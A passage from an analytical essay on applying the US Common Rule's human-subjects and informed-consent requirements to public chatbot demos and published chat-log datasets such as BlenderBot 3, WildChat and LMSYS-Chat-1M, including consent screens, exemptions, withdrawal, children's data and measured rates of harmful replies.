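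Visitors come closest to being human subjects when researchers score how likely they are to be trolls, because a measure of someone's trustworthiness is, in the ordinary sense, information about that person.

The filter that Meta applied before training its final chatbot can fairly be described as only a check on the quality of its data, much as an employer checks a worker's output without studying the worker. That description fits the research by Ju and colleagues less well, because they were testing a general idea, that people's past contributions help to predict whether their next one will be good. Most of their tests used simulated trolls, which aren't living individuals and so can't be human subjects, but one test used real visitors' conversations.

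The definition could therefore cover a visitor when researchers studied her reliability but not when Meta trained on her click, even though she did the same thing in both cases. Under Loyola's approach, all of these uses would be human-subjects research, because Meta interacted with the visitors and published the results.

### Identifiable private information

A person can be a subject without interacting with the investigator if the investigator uses identifiable private information about her. Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where someone "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It is also private if she provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that nobody will make it public, as with a medical record. Information is identifiable if the person's identity is attached to it or the investigator can readily work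 out whose it is.

A customer of a commercial chatbot has a stronger claim to be a human subject than a visitor to a research demo. If she tells the chatbot her diagnosis while logged in under her own name, she probably doesn't expect the company to publish the conversation. If the company's researchers study it with her account details attached, they are using identifiable private information. WildChat's visitors had agreed that the team could publish their conversations, so it is difficult to call those conversations private. BlenderBot 3's visitors had also accepted terms that allowed publication, but anyone who used the checkbox to keep a conversation out of the released data had good reason to expect that it would stay out.

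People who have never used a chatbot can also be subjects in this way. If a user pastes in an email from her sister about a divorce, the developer receives private information about the sister, who has not consented. If the email names the sister, she may fit the definition better than the user does.

Federal agencies can change how they interpret "identifiable" by issuing guidance, without amending the rule. They must reexamine the term at least every four years, with advice from experts on re-identification, and must also consider which technologies produce identifiable information. If agencies concluded that modern AI could readily identify people from their chats, more research on chat logs would come under the rule.

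### How splitting a study can avoid review

Kaushik and colleagues describe a loophole that arises when one team collects data and another analyzes the people who produced it. Several teams had paid crowdworkers to write examples for tests of language understanding, trained models on the examples, and published the examples with anonymous worker numbers. These teams had interacted with the workers but analyzed only the examples.

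Geva and colleagues then used the published data to study the workers. They found that models trained on examples from one group of workers did not generalize to examples from another, and they trained models to predict which worker had written a text. They never interacted with the workers, and the data was anonymous. Perhaps none of these studies needed review, although a single team that did all the same work would have needed it.

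A single team can get the same result by splitting its project into two studies. In the first, it collects the data and analyzes only what is not about the workers. It then anonymizes the data and proposes a second study, which is about the workers.

Anonymity gives people some protection against later misuse of their information, but it isn't evidence that researchers treated them well while collecting it. Kaushik and colleagues point to a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The project's researchers also sorted offensive language by type, so someone with the full dataset could infer which workers were most inclined to use each type.

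The loophole depends partly on fairly new wording. Under the version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a person became a subject once an investigator doing research obtained data about her through interaction. The 2018 revision added that the investigator must also use, study or analyze the information. Yet Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, a summary of the revision, describes the definition as "substantively unchanged". If that is correct, a team that gathers information about people and publishes it for others to study may count as "using" it. The loophole would then be narrower than Kaushik and colleagues suggest, and official guidance might be enough to close it.

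### Research on WildChat's users

Several papers from 2026 use WildChat's published conversations to study the people who had them. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used anonymized IP addresses to follow 7,955 users across about 140,000 conversations. They found that people settle into their own ways of wording requests within three to five conversations. Phrases that users tried early recurred 5 to 50 times more often, and people worded requests for emotional support quite differently from their other requests. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed WildChat's users over time and found that individuals changed their habits very little.

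Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, tried to correct for people who use more than one address by combining addresses that were in the same state and had sent very similar requests. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. They found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. They also described types of user, including "infinite story demanders", who repeatedly ask for versions of the same story, sometimes for months. The paper charts the activity of the most prolific fiction user, prints a series of one user's story requests with dates and times, and compares some of this reading to consuming pornography.

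*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict et al., 2026) studied how people revise their requests for stories. It too merged addresses that had sent near-identical requests, and identified 2,604 "inferred users" who had revised or repeated a request. The study depended on linking conversations, because 94.2% of the revisions it traced were in a different conversation from the request being revised. About 43.5% of the story requests were sexually explicit or contained similar material. Among users who requested both explicit and other stories, the explicit ones went through more versions. The study also examined how people tried again after a model refused a request.

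All of these studies are about the users, and the last two cover intimate subjects, but the teams handled ethics review differently. Microsoft Research's internal ethics, privacy and compliance review approved the study by Hicke and Tomlinson, although the privacy measures they describe mainly concern their data from Bing Copilot. Gupta and colleagues did not ask their university's IRB for approval, because the data was already public. Deshmukh and colleagues decided for themselves that they didn't need a review. They reasoned that they had not interacted with the users and that the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Antoniak and Walsh worked on both papers.

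Deshmukh and colleagues are probably right about the current Common Rule, but a person also counts as a subject if an investigator "generates" identifiable private information about her. Linking conversations from several addresses creates a fuller record of a person, which could make her recognizable when no single conversation would. The researchers say they did not try to connect the records to real people, but the definition also applies if an investigator could readily do so.

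The argument that the data is public is slightly different. The rule exempts research on publicly available identifiable private information even if it involves human subjects. The researchers would not need an IRB's approval under either argument.

Without a reviewer, each team chose its own precautions. Deshmukh and colleagues paraphrased their examples and released reference numbers instead of the conversations. Other researchers have to get the text from WildChat itself, so they won't find conversations that users have asked WildChat to remove. Gupta and colleagues discussed the privacy risks, judged that they had been reduced enough, and released the fiction conversations and a website for exploring them. An IRB might have approved both plans, but it could have asked why Gupta's team didn't take the same precautions as Deshmukh's.

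### Two proposed remedies

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the Common Rule so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" information obtained through interaction. A team that planned to publish data about people would then need an IRB's approval before collecting it, even if it intended to remove their names. Other researchers could use the published data without review, as long as they didn't try to identify anyone.

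With this change, a public chatbot would be reviewed before launch, when a board can still ask for a clearer notice or a better safety filter. However, the change would affect a great many projects, because a researcher could learn something about a person from almost any chat log that person typed.

It would also not affect later studies. An IRB would have reviewed WildChat before it opened, but researchers in 2026 could still have linked users' conversations and described their habits without review, provided that they didn't try to identify the users.

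The new word also wouldn't help when a team keeps its data and splits its own work into two studies. For such cases, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards consider a team's whole portfolio, meaning a set of studies with related aims, an idea they take from drug development. This approach would have suited Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 well, since the same company ran the demo, tested ways of detecting trolls, retrained the chatbot and interviewed people about using it. A board that saw all these plans together would have struggled to conclude that none of them was about the visitors.

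The drawback is that researchers would have to say in advance what questions they might use the data to answer, which machine learning researchers often don't know. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that researchers consult their board early about which new questions would change the project's status. This could work within one laboratory, but a laboratory can't list the questions that outsiders will have when they download its data years later. Even if HHS adopted both remedies, most research on published conversations would still go ahead without review.

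### Exemptions for low-risk research

Research that involves human subjects may still be exempt from most of the rule's requirements. Section 46.104(d) lists eight exemptions. Those for classroom teaching, public benefit programs and taste tests have little to do with chatbots, but the other five might apply.

| Exemption | What it covers | Possible use for chatbot research |
|---|---|---|
| (d)(2) | Tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior | A questionnaire about the chatbot; open-ended chat is a poor fit |
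| (d)(3) | Benign behavioral interventions with adults who agree beforehand | A demo whose replies are unlikely to offend |
| (d)(4) | Later research on identifiable private information that is public, or that the investigator records without identities | A study of published chat logs |
| (d)(7) | Storage of identifiable information for later research, with broad consent | A developer's archive of chats linked to accounts |
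| (d)(8) | Later research on identifiable information, with broad consent | A new study that uses such an archive |

The exemptions for surveys and benign interventions also require one of three safeguards. The investigator can keep records from which nobody could readily identify the subjects, or show that disclosure would not reasonably expose them to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Otherwise, an IRB must carry out a limited review of the privacy protections. A team that plans to publish chat logs would struggle to show that disclosure is harmless if some conversations are sexual or describe crimes, so it would probably have to make sure that people can't readily be identified.

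A chatbot demo may fit the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, which covers adults who agree in advance and give written responses. One of the regulation's examples is an online game. The intervention must also be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the investigator must have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing".

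BlenderBot 3 would probably have failed this last condition. Meta had given the chatbot a filter for unsafe replies and let visitors mark replies as inappropriate, so it must have expected some offensive replies to get through. Meta could have argued that most visitors would see nothing offensive, and that the condition is about subjects in general. In its stricter guidance, Oregon State University asks reviewers to consider whether the research could be offensive or harmful for "any prospective participants". A developer that opens a chatbot to the public partly to find out when it offends people would probably not meet that standard.

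The requirement that an intervention be brief can also be hard to meet. A ten-minute chat with a visitor who never returns is brief, but the heaviest WildChat users came back for months. A demo that doesn't qualify for an exemption can still go ahead, but an IRB must review it first if the rule applies.

### Who decides that a study is exempt

Kaushik and colleagues state that researchers can't declare their own work exempt, because an IRB must certify it, and they cite section 46.109(a) of the regulation. Their claim is stricter than that section, which gives IRBs authority over exempt research only where limited IRB review is a condition of the exemption. Limited review is required for the two exemptions that rely on broad consent, and for surveys and benign interventions when the investigator keeps identifiable records.

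HHS confirms the narrower reading in its answers to common questions. It explains that the regulations don't specify who may decide that a study is exempt, and don't require anyone besides the investigator to take part. It recommends against letting investigators decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. Even so, it would accept a system in which a researcher completes a good checklist, files it with the institution and starts work at once. These answers cite section numbers from before the 2018 revision, but the current text has no general requirement that an IRB certify exemptions either.

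Institutions can set stricter rules, and many researchers will encounter the requirement in that form. For example, the Veterans Health Administration's *Guidance on Exempt Research Determination* (2014) required investigators to submit their proposals to an IRB for a decision. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* describes a lighter process, in which researchers assess their own studies and the compliance office checks the result, with help from an IRB member when the exemption requires limited review. A researcher who skips these steps may break the institution's policy even if the study is exempt under federal law.

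## What users agree to, and what makes consent valid

If a chatbot demo is research on human subjects and no exemption covers it, its makers must obtain informed consent or persuade an IRB to waive it. BlenderBot 3, the LMSYS site and WildChat all made visitors agree to something before they could chat. A click may be enough to form a contract, but consent to research must also meet the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). Developers not covered by the Common Rule can still use these conditions as a checklist.

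### What the Common Rule requires

Researchers must ask people before involving them in a study, give them a proper chance to consider it, and minimize coercion and undue influence. The request must be in language they can understand. It must open with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part, and the rest must help people weigh those reasons rather than list unconnected facts. Researchers can't ask anyone to give up legal rights or to excuse them from liability for negligence. A company that built its consent screen from ordinary terms of service could easily break this rule, because such terms often limit the company's liability.

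When researchers ask for consent, they must tell people that the activity is research, what it is for, what will happen and how long it will take. They must describe the foreseeable risks, the benefits people can reasonably expect, and how far they will keep identifying records confidential. They must give a contact for questions and make clear that people can refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty. If a study involves more than minimal risk, meaning more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations, researchers must also explain whether anyone injured can get compensation or treatment.

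When researchers ask for consent to collect identifiable private information, they must either warn people that they might remove the identifiers and then use or share the information for other studies without asking again, or promise not to.

The rule requires some items only where appropriate, such as an explanation of what happens when someone withdraws, or a warning that people's blood or tissue may be used for commercial profit. It doesn't require a similar warning about conversations, so a developer might meet every requirement without telling the woman who complained about the ibuprofen answer that her complaint could help sell a product.

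Subjects normally sign an IRB-approved form, on paper or electronically, and receive a copy. The rule allows exceptions, but clicking through a website without keeping a record of the text differs greatly from the usual procedure.

### When a board can waive consent

An IRB can waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, the board must also find that the researchers could not practicably use de-identified information instead. Where appropriate, the researchers have to give subjects more information afterwards.

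A team running a public demo would have trouble showing that asking users for consent is impracticable, since all three teams did ask and still collected hundreds of thousands of conversations. Researchers who study old chat logs have a better case, because they usually can't contact people they know only by a scrambled IP address.

Under the same conditions, a board can approve a request that omits or changes some of the required information. For instance, it might let researchers leave out the expected duration of a demo, because visitors decide when to stop chatting. But it can't relax the rules about how researchers ask for consent, so it couldn't approve a notice that visitors would not understand.

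If someone refuses a request for broad consent, which is permission to store identifiable information and reuse it in future studies, an institutional review board can't later waive consent for that use. A visitor who opted out of sharing a conversation with BlenderBot 3 seems to deserve the same protection, although a checkbox probably tells people too little to count as a formal request for broad consent.

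### What visitors to the three demos saw

BlenderBot 3 opened with a cover page that described the research and asked visitors to accept terms and conditions. According to Meta AI, visitors had to be over 18, acknowledge that the demo was for research and entertainment only and could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Meta later classified many conversations as adversarial, so many visitors probably missed or ignored that last condition.

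The chat page had a pre-ticked box labeled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research". Visitors who objected had to notice the box and untick it. Visitors who never saw it would have left it ticked, so a conversation's inclusion in the released data doesn't establish that the visitor agreed to share it.

The label was also too reassuring. In its technical report, Meta AI promised to take steps to remove identifying information from the data, which is a weaker promise than anonymity. The report also describes the box as an option for users who don't want a conversation "recorded", but the label mentions only sharing. A visitor who unticked the box could not have told from the label whether Meta would still keep a copy. In other ways the demo was unusually open. Visitors could see what the chatbot had stored about them in its long-term memory, and click on a reply to see how the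 chatbot had produced it.

Visitors to the LMSYS site had to accept terms of use, which Zheng and colleagues treat as consent to the release of their conversations. WildChat users were asked for consent twice, first in a data agreement and then in a pop-up that read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Gupta and colleagues consider the pop-up the clearer of the two.

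The table compares these steps with the main elements of informed consent. A dash marks an element missing from the published descriptions of a project's consent steps, though the actual consent screens may have included it.

| Element | BlenderBot 3 | LMSYS site | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cover page described the research | — | Agreement covered collection and release for research |
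| Foreseeable risks | Untrue or offensive statements | — | — |
| Confidentiality | Terms allowed the release of selected conversations; the box called them "anonymized" | Terms allowed the release of conversations | Pop-up warned that data might be published or shared |
| Voluntariness | Visitors could chat without sharing | Visitors had to accept the terms to chat | Visitors had to accept both steps to chat |
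| Withdrawal | Visitors could untick the box for any conversation | — | Users can ask the team to remove conversations |
| Contact for questions | — | — | — |

Meta's notice covered the most topics and gave visitors the most choice. WildChat's pop-up did better at telling people that strangers might read what they typed, which is probably what they would most want to know. BlenderBot 3's risk warning concerned what the chatbot might say to visitors, and the word "anonymized" may have led them to underestimate what their own messages could reveal.

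### Do people read consent forms?

One objection to all three notices is that people don't read such notices. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that support this. Ghandour and colleagues found that 65% of people spent less than 30 seconds on an online consent form of more than 800 words. In a study by Varnhagen and colleagues, participants could recall less than 10% of the form, and 35% admitted skimming it or not reading it. Higher stakes don't necessarily make people read more carefully. Lavelle-Jones and colleagues found that 69% of patients about to have surgery had signed the consent form without reading it carefully.

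People who miss a detail in a consent form can misunderstand their options. In a medical study by Cassileth and colleagues, more than a quarter of participants believed they had to sign the form to get any treatment, although it listed alternatives.

Xiao and colleagues cite two reviews covering more than 70 studies, which found that simpler wording, shorter consent forms and interactive features had limited effects. Dresden and Levitt found that people remembered more from a form with simpler words and less unnecessary information, but other researchers found that concise forms didn't improve comprehension. Quizzing people on the form before they sign seems to work better than redesigning it.

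Xiao and colleagues tested a more ambitious design, a chatbot called Rumi that went through the consent form section by section and answered questions. They recruited American adults through the paid research platform Prolific for a survey about problematic social media use. They randomly assigned them to Rumi or an ordinary online form, and analyzed data from 119 participants in each group.

| Measure | Ordinary form | Rumi |
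|---|---|---|
| Average time on consent | 1.24 minutes | 7.75 minutes |
| Comprehension score | 46% | 61% |
| Words recalled, out of 2 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Trust in the researcher, out of 7 | 4.92 | 5.60 |

Comprehension improved by about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a change in how researchers present a form. Participants asked Rumi 449 questions, and it answered about 86% of them. More than a quarter of the questions about the study concerned risks, such as whether their information would be safe. Even so, people who had spent nearly eight minutes on the form got about two-fifths of the comprehension test wrong.

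The experiment can't show whether people learned more because of the conversation or because they spent six times as long on the form. It is also unclear whether the higher trust is good, because a friendly chatbot could make people trust researchers who don't deserve it. Consent is supposed to help people judge for themselves whether researchers deserve their trust. However, two people explicitly declined to join the study after talking to the chatbot, Rumi.

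Visitors to a public demo would probably be less patient than Prolific's paid participants. Someone who wants a birthday poem won't spend eight minutes discussing data protection first, and requiring this discussion would drive away most visitors.

People can only decide that a notice isn't worth reading if they have a rough idea of what it might contain. Many visitors to the demos might guess that a chatbot's makers will keep their conversations, but they are less likely to guess that the makers will let anyone download them. Defenders of the demos can reply that adults are entitled to skip a notice if they think little is at stake. This is reasonable up to a point, since people routinely accept small risks without reading the terms, but it assumes that visitors know roughly what they are accepting.

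The evidence therefore supports a very short notice about the fact visitors least expect, perhaps followed by a one-question quiz: "Who will be able to read this conversation?" A visitor who answered "only the researchers" would see a correction before typing anything. WildChat's pop-up gave such a notice, but without the quiz. The quiz would take a few seconds, and the answers would show how many visitors had understood, which a record of clicks can't do.

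Even a well-designed notice will leave some people uninformed, so researchers can't rely on consent alone to protect them. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, argue that ethics boards should enforce safeguards even though participants view those safeguards differently. In a demo, for example, researchers would have to remove personal details whether or not visitors had agreed to their publication.

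### Whether free access is an undue inducement

WildChat gave people free use of GPT-4 when it was otherwise a paid product. An offer becomes an undue inducement when it is so attractive that people take risks against their better judgment. The concern is most serious for people with few alternatives. Gupta and colleagues suggest that WildChat's users may have included people with low incomes and people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, though nobody knows how many.

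The usual reply is that this was a fair trade. Under the regulation, people who refuse must not lose benefits "to which the subject is otherwise entitled", and nobody was entitled to free access to GPT-4. Visitors could also reveal as little about themselves as they liked. For example, a programmer could get useful help from WildChat with a few lines of code while revealing very little.

This reply works for the programmer but is weaker for somebody who can't afford a therapist and uses the free chatbot to talk about her marriage. She gives up more privacy than the programmer for the same service, and she may be less able to go elsewhere. The offer's value is modest in both cases, so "undue" seems too strong a word for most of WildChat's users. The problem is that users who need the service more give up more privacy to get it.

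BlenderBot 3 avoided much of this difficulty by letting visitors chat without sharing their conversations. This would have been expensive for WildChat, whose team was paying for GPT-4 on a limited budget. A cheaper option would be to give each visitor a few private conversations, or to let visitors withhold one conversation for every several they share. Either would let people ask sensitive questions privately, and the team would learn how often they wanted to.

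### Agreeing to research that nobody has planned

A visitor who clicked "OK" in 2023 could not have known what researchers would do with her conversations in 2026. She had reason to expect that somebody would read them, but probably not that literary scholars would chart months of her story requests. Gupta and colleagues, who did this, wonder how many users read the agreement or fully understood its implications. They justify the study by citing the users' explicit consent and the urgent need to learn how people use these tools.

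The Common Rule's provisions on broad consent address this kind of uncertainty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, researchers must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. They must also say what kinds of institutions might carry out the research and how long the information will be kept, which can be indefinitely. Unless researchers plan to tell people about each study, they must warn them that they won't be told and that they might have refused some of the studies if asked. WildChat's pop-up alone would not meet the requirement to describe the research, because it tells users that others may get the data but not what the data may be used for.

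Broad consent applies to identifiable information. For information without identifiers, the rule requires only a short warning that researchers might reuse it without asking again. Users whose names are removed can therefore be given much less explanation. That makes sense if the main danger is that somebody will recognize the user, but less sense if she objects to being studied at all, even when nobody learns her name.

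A project without accounts or email addresses can't practically ask users for consent again before every study, and collecting addresses to do so would make the data more identifying. A more specific notice would be easy, though. WildChat could have said that researchers might study users' habits, including private or sexual ones, as well as the chatbot's replies. Some visitors would have left, which would have suggested that some people who agreed to the shorter notice would have refused if they had understood it.

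### Withdrawing after the data is public

The Common Rule requires that subjects be free to stop taking part at any time, and a public demo meets this requirement because visitors can close the page. The rule doesn't require researchers to then erase the data they have already collected. Where appropriate, researchers must explain what withdrawal will involve. For a published chat log, they would have to explain that withdrawing may not remove copies other people have already downloaded.

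Public conversation datasets are quickly copied into other datasets. In *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) combined WildChat, conversations from Chatbot Arena and several smaller datasets into a collection of over 2.3 million conversations. Gupta and colleagues released WildChat's fiction conversations as a separate dataset. If a user asks the WildChat team to remove a story, the team can delete it from the original, but it may remain in both of these collections and on the computers of people who downloaded any of the three. Deleting the story also doesn't remove its influence on models already trained on it.

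A user who wants a conversation removed may also have trouble proving that she wrote it. Without an account, she may have to describe the conversation and persuade the team that it was hers, which reveals her identity to people who did not previously know it. The ShareLM project gives each contributor a random identification number that she can use to show which conversations are hers.

Newspapers and books can't be fully recalled after publication either, but people who write for a newspaper know that they are publishing. Developers should therefore put more effort into the period before release, when deletion still works. They could hold conversations for a few months and show visitors how to remove them. After release, they could make everyone who downloads the data agree to apply later deletions. People who download WildChat or the Chatbot Arena data already have to accept terms, so this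 condition would fit the existing procedure, although it would be difficult to enforce.

### How commercial chatbots differ

Visitors to a research demo at least know that it is an experiment, whereas customers of a commercial chatbot have come to use a product. Companies often train on these customers' conversations unless they opt out, and customers may learn this only from a privacy policy, or not at all.

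What users agree to can be far from research consent. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) says the company uses what people share with its AI features "to improve our products and for other purposes". That phrase would not be an adequate statement of purpose under the Common Rule, because it doesn't exclude any use.

Some people contribute data without having chosen to use a chatbot. Meta (2025) explains that businesses may use its AI to answer their customers, and that Meta may use the customers' messages to improve its AI. A man who writes to a shop about a late parcel will see that the reply is "generated by AI", but he won't learn from this label that his complaint may help train the AI. He may also have no other convenient way to reach the shop.

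Even people who press a button to publish may not realize they are making something public. In 2025 Meta's AI app had a public feed of users' conversations, and Meta said that people knew they were sharing them. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a campaign page calling for changes to the app, pointed to posts that seemed to reveal medical problems, work troubles and personal data. It blamed the lack of clear signs that sharing meant going public. Campaigners have an interest in finding the worst examples, and some users may have posted deliberately. Still, even though the feature was designed for sharing, it is hard to believe that everyone who published a medical complaint meant to.

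The case for training by default is that it exposes people less than publication does, since a company can train a model on a conversation without letting strangers read it. An opt-out also protects the customers who care most. Training by default improves the data too, because if companies had to ask first, many people would ignore the question, and those who agreed might differ from everybody else. But customers who leave a setting alone may never have seen it, so their inaction is poor evidence that they agree. They may also have logged in under their own names and told the chatbot things they would not have typed into an experimental website.

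Asking people to choose gives better evidence of agreement than relying on a setting they have to find, provided the screen presents both options equally. Anthropic's 2025 change of terms let people with personal Claude accounts choose whether their data could be used for training, but tied that choice to how long the company keeps the data. A customer can't agree to training without also letting the company keep her conversations for five years. The Common Rule doesn't forbid combining these choices, but asking separately about training, storage and publication would reveal more about what people accept.

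### Children and age checks

Children generally can't give legally effective consent to research, so federal rules normally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Access to BlenderBot 3 was limited to adults, which avoided these rules, but the limit depended on visitors telling the truth about their age. The LMSYS site and WildChat didn't require an account, so neither team could reliably tell how old its visitors were.

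A false statement about age may protect a developer in a dispute, but it doesn't make a 14-year-old capable of consenting. Gupta and colleagues cite a report that more than half of the users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, belong to Generation Z or the generation after it. Many in Generation Z are adults, so the figure doesn't show how many users are children, but it makes it unlikely that an open chatbot attracts only adults.

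Children's conversations are harder to remove from published logs. A company that discovers a child's account can close it and delete the conversations, but researchers who publish anonymous logs don't know which conversations are children's. Searching for messages that sound young would miss many children and wrongly exclude many adults.

Stronger age checks reduce users' privacy. A demo that required an identity document would exclude most children, but it would also collect the legal names of people who came because they didn't need an account. As a compromise, researchers could ask for a date of birth without hinting at the required age, warn plainly that the conversations will become public, and discard any conversation in which a user mentions being under 18. Some children would still get through, so researchers should choose the other safeguards with them in mind.

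### Volunteers and recruited panels

Other projects have obtained clearer agreement by finding people who want to contribute. ShareLM is a browser extension that people install to donate their conversations with chatbots. After a volunteer accepts the terms, a banner at the top of any supported chatbot page shows that the extension is recording and gives her a button to stop it. Conversations stay on her own computer for 24 hours, so she can reread them and delete any she regrets before the researchers receive them. Software on the project's server then tries to remove names, addresses and phone numbers, and the researchers check the data by hand before each release.

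The terms are frank. They explain what the project collects and why, name the researchers, give a contact address, and state that taking part is voluntary and limited to adults. They also warn volunteers that the content of a conversation could identify them, and that somebody has very likely saved an old copy of any data already released. An IRB approved the project. However, the terms describe conversations with "open" language models, while the extension also works with ChatGPT. The banner would alert a volunteer to this, but the mismatch shows how easily a consent notice can become outdated when software changes.

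ShareLM's weakness is that few people use the extension, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the 2.3 million conversations in their collection seem to come from earlier projects. They tested the extension on 10 people, who rated their first experience with it 4.7 out of 5 on average. Half said they had used the pop-up window to rate or delete conversations. Such control makes the consent more meaningful, but it also creates the gap in sensitive conversations that OpenAI's researchers warned about. A banner announcing the recording could also make people more careful about what they type.

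An earlier extension, ShareGPT, suggests that voluntary sharing can reach a useful scale. Its users had to click a button for each conversation they wanted to share, and it still gathered more than 400,000 conversations. About 90,000 of these became a public dataset before the service closed its data connection. Clicking to share a conversation shows a more definite intention than leaving a box ticked, but the person may not have expected developers to train on it.

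OpenAssistant asked volunteers to create training material directly. Zheng and colleagues count 66,497 conversations in 35 languages from 13,500 people, whereas the 338,704 conversations in an early Anthropic dataset came from only 143 people. OpenAssistant's contributors knew they were helping to build an AI system, so they shared the project's purpose, and hardly any of them could have been surprised to see the results in a dataset.

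People wrote both the users' questions and the assistant's replies in OpenAssistant, which makes the conversations good examples for a model to imitate. But they can't show how a real chatbot fails. They also can't show how a worried person responds when it does, because a volunteer who makes up a question about ibuprofen doesn't need the answer.

Researchers can also recruit people to talk to real models. PRISM, a project by Kirk and colleagues, collected conversations and preferences from people born in 75 countries, using 21 language models. Recruiting lets researchers decide whose views to include, which they can't do with a public website. It also lets them explain the study before anyone begins, as OpenAI and MIT did in their trial on loneliness, which paid participants who finished.

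Paying participants limits how much data a project can afford. At $12 an hour, the rate Xiao and colleagues paid, a ten-minute conversation costs $2, so a dataset as large as LMSYS-Chat-1M would cost about $2 million in payments alone. Paid participants also chat because a researcher has asked them to. They can discuss a real problem if they have one, but few will need urgent advice during those ten minutes, and they know a researcher will read whatever they say.

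## Harmful outputs shown to users and data annotators

Meta knew before launching BlenderBot 3 that the model could be offensive. When Meta AI tested it without its filters, at least one of three detection tools flagged 1.1% of its replies in safe conversations and 27.8% in conversations designed to provoke it. Meta expected the filters to catch many such replies and hoped to learn from the rest. A demo run for this purpose finds safety failures by exposing users to them. The woman with the ibuprofen question has to receive bad medical advice before the developer can learn from it.

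Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new drug. They estimate the risk first, then try the drug on a few informed volunteers before giving it to many people. Chatbot developers can do both, though their risks are harder to estimate.

### Minimal risk when chatbots are everywhere

Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent only if a study poses minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations.

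When Meta launched its BlenderBot 3 demo in August 2022, ChatGPT did not exist and few Americans had talked to anything similar. By early 2025, more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT every week (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Read literally, the rule could treat the same demo, with identical replies, as riskier than daily life in 2022 but not in 2026. AI companies could then lower the standard for research by selling a risky product to enough people.

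A better reading of "minimal risk" compares a study's risks with those that people reasonably accept, which are fewer than the risks they take. Many people text while driving, but no review board would classify a study as minimal risk if it asked them to do so.

The risk a demo adds also depends on what people would have done without it. Someone who would otherwise have asked ChatGPT ran little extra risk of a bad answer by using WildChat, which passed questions to OpenAI's models. But many visitors to BlenderBot 3 came because of an advertisement or a news story, and would probably not have talked to a chatbot that day. Anyone who used a demo instead of asking a pharmacist got their answer from a less safe source.

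The most likely harmful outputs can differ from the most severe ones. An insult in one reply out of a hundred is unpleasant, but most people who use social media have read worse. A reply that encourages a suicidal person could be fatal, so it isn't an ordinary risk even if it is rare. A board would need separate estimates for these two kinds of reply, and the published figures are mostly about insults.

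### How often the chatbots produced harmful messages

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge about 13,000 messages from BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three people read each message, and the majority decided. Zhao and colleagues checked WildChat with two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's and Detoxify. They also ran OpenAI's classifier on 1,000 sampled examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Conversations | Who or what judged them | Chatbot's messages judged harmful | Users' messages judged harmful |
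|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, all | Majority of three crowdworkers | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| BlenderBot 3, standard | Majority of three crowdworkers | 0.59% | 4.8% |
| BlenderBot 3, adversarial | Majority of three crowdworkers | 2.4% | 23.0% |
| WildChat | At least one of two classifiers | 6.58% | 10.46% |
| WildChat | Both classifiers | 2.50% | 3.73% |
| WildChat | OpenAI's classifier | 5.18% | 6.05% |
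| LMSYS-Chat-1M, small sample | OpenAI's classifier | 4.12% | 3.08% |

The crowdworkers marked messages as "inappropriate", while the classifiers detected toxic language, so these figures don't show whether BlenderBot 3 was safer than the models behind WildChat.

Xu and colleagues analyzed conversations containing 2.76 million messages from BlenderBot 3. If 1.1% of these were inappropriate, visitors received about 30,000 inappropriate messages in 15 weeks. Separate estimates for the two kinds of conversation give almost the same total, with about 11,600 inappropriate messages in standard conversations (one for every 14 conversations) and about 19,200 in adversarial ones (one for every three).

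Visitors flagged only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate. Even if every flag was justified, they reported fewer than one in ten of the messages that crowdworkers would have objected to. A developer that relied on complaints would have badly underestimated how often the chatbot produced such messages.

The estimate of 30,000 is rough. About half of the 13,000 judged messages came from the chatbot, so the 1.1% is based on only about 70 inappropriate messages. From sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere between about 23,000 and 38,000. The estimate also leaves out conversations that visitors chose not to share, which may have been worse than average.

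Different judges would have produced a different number. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023), a large panel of American raters and Google's safety experts judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The experts disagreed with the panel's majority on 34% of them, and in most of these cases the experts saw a danger that the majority had missed. The conversations were unusually provocative, but the result suggests that a majority vote can be a lenient test.

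A larger gap is that a polite, confident and false answer about ibuprofen would probably not have counted as "inappropriate", although it could do more harm than an insult.

WildChat's classifiers often disagreed too. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. The true rate is therefore probably closer to 6.58% than to 2.50%. A rate of 6.58% would mean about 174,000 toxic replies across WildChat's 2.6 million exchanges.

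### Replies that people asked for

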